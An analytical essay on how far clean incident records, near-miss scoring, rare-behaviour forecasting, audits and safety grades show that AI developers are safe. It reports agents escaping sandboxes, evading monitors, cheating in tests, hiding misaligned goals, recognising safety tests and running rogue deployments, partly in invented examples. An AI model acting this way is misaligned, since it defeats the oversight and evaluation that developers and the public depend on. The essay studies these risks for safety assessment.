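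Claim 3.1, the argument from experience, is one of four arguments for the stronger conclusion that such misalignment is "very unlikely". The other three draw on Anthropic's experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, the training that the new models received, and direct tests of their behaviour. Four arguments give more support than one, but the argument from experience and the one from direct tests would both fail if a model could hide its goals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two checks each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide from both, they will both miss it about 6% of the time.

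Anthropic lists four limitations, and they apply fairly directly to these premises. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would make Anthropic less likely to notice a misaligned predecessor. Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, making new models less like the old ones. Finally, some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and Claim 3.1 does not cover that kind.

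The record itself also has a known gap. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the predecessors, and Anthropic found it only in August, after the period the report covers ended on 15 July. One break-in during a misconfigured test does not show severe pervasive misalignment, so it doesn't refute the claim, but the delay in finding it makes it harder to be confident that $R$ is small.

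### Low risk because of limited capability

In their October review of this part of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

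The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised its evaluators. They judged whether the argument supported its conclusion and took no new measurements of the models. Still, they accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the credit that a reader might draw from it.

Limited model capability lowers every developer's incident rate, whatever its safety skill. Fir and Hazel are two invented developers. Fir's models attempt something seriously harmful once a year, and its safeguards miss 10% of attempts. Hazel's models make ten such attempts a year, and its safeguards miss half. At any given level of capability, Hazel's incident rate is 50 times Fir's.

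While only one in 1,000 unblocked attempts by the models succeeds, Fir has 0.0001 incidents a year and Hazel has 0.005. Hazel then has a 98% chance of going four years without an incident, so a clean record favours Fir by only 1.02 to one. If better models succeed half the time and neither company changes its practices, the rates rise to 0.05 and 2.5. Fir then has a 95% chance of getting through one year without an incident, and Hazel has an 8% chance. The earlier record was almost useless for telling the companies apart, and a customer who trusted Hazel because of it would have learned of the greater risk only after attempts had become much more likely to succeed.

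The protection that comes from limited capability may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI systems taking over AI research, and METR had access to far more internal data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

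### What may carry over between generations

A developer's earlier models still provide some evidence about how its next one will behave. Anthropic attributes the 2026 incidents in its cybersecurity tests partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in the documentation of earlier models. If bad tendencies persist from one model to the next, good ones probably do too, and a tendency that was absent from several models in a row is less likely to appear in the next. The example also shows that a developer can know about a tendency and still fail to prevent the incidents it leads to.

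*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offers a broader reason to expect continuity. It observes that this year's misbehaving agents were bad at hiding their traces and became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm. If that pattern holds, a poor process will usually produce visible minor failures before a disaster, and a developer whose earlier models had few such failures deserves some credit. Other researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly as they improve. If they do, the warnings would become rarer as the danger grew.

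Much of a developer's practice also outlasts any one model, since the same people, monitoring tools and review procedures may serve several generations. Faults in them last too. For example, biological filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months. A record that covers several models is therefore better evidence about the company than about its latest model.

How much of a developer's record carries over to a new model depends on how much the model has changed. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic considers Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. Experience with Mythos 5 should therefore be a better guide to Model 2 than experience with earlier models was to Mythos Preview. But small changes still add up over several generations. If each new model has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of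 keeping the relevant tendencies of the one before, the chance that they last through five generations is 59%.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly models could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. So a model may have much the same tendencies as its predecessor and still be far more dangerous in one area. If the earlier model had many chances to break a rule to finish a task and rarely did so, that is useful evidence about its successor. But the fact that it never broke into a well-defended network is no evidence about whether its successor will, if the earlier model simply didn't know how.

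## Near misses, tests and audits as additional evidence

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are so rare that counting them shows little about nuclear safety in any one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies near misses and estimates how close each came to such an accident. AI developers also have many near misses. They can also learn about rare harms from forecasts, better tests and inspections of their practices.

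### How the NRC scores near misses

In 1978 a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of operating data. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A *precursor* is an event or fault that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage.

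The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two scores. When an event requires the safety systems to act, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They treat equipment that had failed as failed and give the rest its usual probability of failure. When equipment was out of action but was not needed, they calculate how much its absence raised the probability of core damage over that period. If both scores apply, they use the higher one. An event usually counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million. If it scores at least one in 1,000, the NRC reports it to Congress as a significant precursor.

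Plant operators submitted 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC screened out 141 and analysed the other 24. It classed nine of those as precursors and found a tenth that had no report. One precursor occurred in July, when a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically. Its emergency generators and backup pumps started, and the NRC estimated the probability of core damage from the event at four in a million.

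The number of precursors can be a poor guide to the total risk. The NRC identified 74 from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count by 49% but the risk, on average, by less than a fifth.

Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect from such events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 166 events from 1969 to 2005 that scored above one in 10,000. Of those, 26 were above one in 1,000, five above one in 100 and three above one in ten. Scoring every event at the bottom of its range gives about 0.36 expected accidents, of which the top three events supply 0.3. The tally can't be complete, because its 262 precursors average about 71 a decade and the NRC says that the lowest ten-year total in the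 programme's history is 74. But any missing events with low scores would hardly change the sum.

The NRC found no significant increase in precursors over the last decade and took this as a sign that operators were managing risk effectively, but the data don't support such a firm conclusion. By a rough calculation, if the precursor rate had steadily doubled over the ten years, a test on 74 events would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. A test for a trend in total risk is weaker still, because the total depends mostly on two events. Individual plants have even less data. The South Texas site, for example, had one precursor before 2024 and then three in that year.

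### A year of near misses at an AI developer

Suppose an AI agent can cause a serious incident only by getting past three safeguards: its sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), a live monitor, and the security of the outside system it attacks. These fail 1%, 10% and 20% of the time (all figures in this example are invented).

| Near miss | Number in the year | Safeguards that might still have failed | Score for each | Total |
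|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to escape while everything is working | 220 | Sandbox, monitor, outside security | 0.0002 | 0.044 |
| Agent escapes through a badly configured sandbox | 3 | Monitor, outside security | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Agent escapes while the monitor is off | 1 | Outside security | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The monitor was off for a month, in which the developer can expect 20 escape attempts. Turning it off raises the chance that each attempt will cause an incident from 0.0002 to 0.002, so the month would score 0.036 even if nothing had escaped. Since an agent did escape that month, we follow the NRC's rule and use only the higher score of 0.2.

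The scores add up to about 0.3 expected incidents. A developer with that incident rate has a 74% chance of a clean year, and from that year alone the rule of three would only bound its rate at three a year. The near misses greatly narrow the range of plausible rates if the failure probabilities are right, but nobody has good estimates of how often a monitor misses an AI agent that is trying to avoid it. The safeguards may also fail together. If agents that can escape a sandbox also evade the monitor half the time, the total rises to 0.72. A developer that fails to notice its near misses will get a low total even if its systems are dangerous.

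METR similarly grades its 44 agent incidents, using two four-tier scales. One measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and the other measures what it did to avoid detection. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The tiers are not probabilities, so we can't add them up to get an expected number of incidents. The 44 cases don't give a rate either, because 18 of them are only the most interesting ones METR found in its own tests, which produced more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

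### The dispute over fixed accident ratios

Many safety managers have used a simpler method, counting minor accidents and assuming that serious ones are a fixed fraction of them. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Frank Bird analysed about 1.7 million accident reports in the 1960s and arrived at one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. If such a ratio were fixed, preventing minor accidents would prevent serious ones in proportion.

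Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original records are lost, and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Defenders can reply that Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind. Whether somebody who slips on a wet floor gets a bruise or a broken hip is largely chance, so fewer slips should mean fewer broken hips. This seems right, but it doesn't justify using a combined count of slips, cuts and gas leaks to predict explosions. The study of ten construction companies found no association between injury rates and deaths.

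Near misses can fall while risk rises. Suppose the invented developer has 110 ordinary escape attempts the following year, down from 220, but two escapes with the monitor off instead of one. Its near misses would fall from 224 to 115, but its expected incidents would rise from 0.30 to 0.48. The near-miss count would also fall if staff stopped reporting them or began to see them as successes, as people tend to do.

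### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A near miss can be scored only after it happens, but in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a developer has not yet seen. An ordinary test records only whether each prompt produced a harmful answer. But a model that nearly always refuses a prompt may occasionally answer it, because its output is partly random. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it will produce a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts with no harmful answers then yields 1,000 probabilities instead of 1,000 zeros, and developers can use the largest ones to judge how close the model is to failing.

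They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ for every prompt in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of its rarity. The highest score among 1,000 prompts, for example, has a rarity of about one in 1,000.
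4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line is an assumption, although the theory gives reasons to expect it for many kinds of data. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The line then implies

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where the fit supplies the constants $C$ and $k$. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of one in 1,000 (invented figures). The left side has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about one in 180 for the worst prompt in 10,000, and one in 49 for the worst in 100,000.

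Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, then applied an extreme-value method to samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

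In another test, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that define its role) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

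The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the samples, but popular models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model they face. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst risk among unseen prompts, and its formula requires the same assumption. Forecasting can therefore correct for having too few test prompts, but not for test prompts that differ from those the model will receive in use.

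### Tests that unsafe models usually fail

A test that unsafe models usually fail and safe ones usually pass needs few trials. When Kaur's skilled attack campaign (90% successful against an unsafe model, 10% against a safe one) fails, the odds shift ninefold towards safety. Kaur measures evidence in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that one bit doubles the odds and independent results can simply be added. A ratio of nine is

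$$\log_2 9\approx 3.17\text{ bits}.$$

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts provides only 0.38 bits of evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

The 90% and 10% are hypothetical, and a real test would need measured rates. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, running the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and recording how often the test reveals it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result. The rate for safe models is harder to measure, because someone would first have to establish that a model is safe.

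A positive control can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance (another invented figure) of recognising the campaigns as tests and behaving well in all of them. It would then pass one campaign 28% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall from nine to 3.2, or 1.7 bits. Five clean campaigns would give a ratio of 3.0, compared with about 59,000 if no model recognised them. That is slightly lower than the ratio for one campaign, because a model that recognises one recognises them all, while a safe model has a 41% chance of failing at least one of the five. Kaur makes the general point that if every result depends on a single decision by the model about how to act when tested, more tests cannot provide more evidence than that decision does.

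The problem is probably growing. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the AIAIAI.FYI news page *AI safety*.

### What an audit would examine

Someone could instead look directly at how a developer works. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These arguments tend to rest on the developer finding no problems when it is ready to release a model. Aerospace engineers test their systems, but consider them safe mainly because of decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A clean record has the same weakness as a clean test at release, since it shows only that nobody has found a serious problem so far.

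*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and see a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records.

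Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they want leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days. An audit can therefore go out of date just as a clean record does, but auditors can repeat it without waiting years.

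METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how much access an outside evaluator can get today. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. If so, we would expect to see no lasting rogue deployment at these companies whether their safeguards were good or bad.

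The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but they could redact confidential information or withdraw without anyone being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It says it depends on good relations with them. The participating companies directly shared only two of the 44 incidents on METR's list, both anonymously. The rest came from METR's own tests and public documents. Because of the anonymity and the lack of comparisons, the exercise is better evidence about the industry than about any one developer.

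### Whether safety grades predict incidents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers. For the summer edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

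The grades depend mainly on public information and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify the companies' claims and admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that does good work in secret will get a low grade, and one that describes its work well may get too high a grade.

Nobody appears to have shown that these grades predict serious incidents. The index's methodology describes how the Institute chose the indicators and how the experts graded them, but does not compare earlier grades with later incidents. Such a comparison for 2026 would not be encouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had incidents that became public, most of them after the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, while xAI had no comparable disclosure. This hardly shows that the grades are useless,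 because the four companies may have had more exposure, several of their incidents came from the same outside tester, and openness can raise both a company's grade and its number of known incidents.

A proper test would need to adjust for exposure and visibility and include many more incidents. In the invented industry of eight developers, it took roughly 20 serious incidents to reliably detect a tenfold difference in safety. It would be more practical to check whether the grades predict milder events, such as safeguards left switched off, although those events might not predict catastrophes either.

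### Combining an audit with a clean record

Let $R$ be a clean record and $A$ a favourable audit. The odds that a developer is careful rather than careless are then

$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid R,A)}{P(\text{careless}\mid R,A)}=\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})}\times\frac{P(R\mid\text{careful})}{P(R\mid\text{careless})}\times\frac{P(A\mid R,\text{careful})}{P(A\mid R,\text{careless})}.$$

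In the invented example, a careful developer has 0.01 serious incidents a year and a careless one has 0.1. If the odds start even, four clean years raise the odds that a developer is careful to 1.4 to one. If an audit passes 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, and the auditors ignore the record, a pass has a likelihood ratio of four, about the same as 15 clean years. It raises the odds to 5.7 to one, or an 85% chance that the developer is careful.

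The $R$ in the last fraction matters because auditors may already have taken the record into account. In an extreme case, they pass every developer with a clean record. A pass then has the same likelihood ratio as the record, and multiplying the two would count the same evidence twice. If the record's ratio were ten to one, the product would be 100 to one, even though the pass added no information.

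Partial influence is more likely. Suppose the auditors pass half of the developers with clean records without inspecting them and inspect the rest properly. Then 90% of the careful developers with clean records and 60% of the careless ones will pass. A pass now multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by 1.5 instead of four, so the chance that the developer is careful is 68%, not 85%.

The AI Safety Index has this problem to some extent, because the summer edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. This indicator would determine only about 2% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted everything equally, but they choose their own weights. Knowing about an incident could also affect how they judge everything else. To reduce this problem, some auditors could assess a company's practices before seeing its incident history. Others could examine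 the incidents, since a company's response to them is important evidence about its practices.

An audit can also make a clean record more informative by checking whether the company would have noticed and disclosed an incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer averages 0.1 serious incidents a year and a careless one averages one. If only 10% of incidents become known at either company, a four-year record with no known incidents is about 1.4 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one. If auditors establish that 90% would have become known, the same record is about 26 times as likely for the careful developer.
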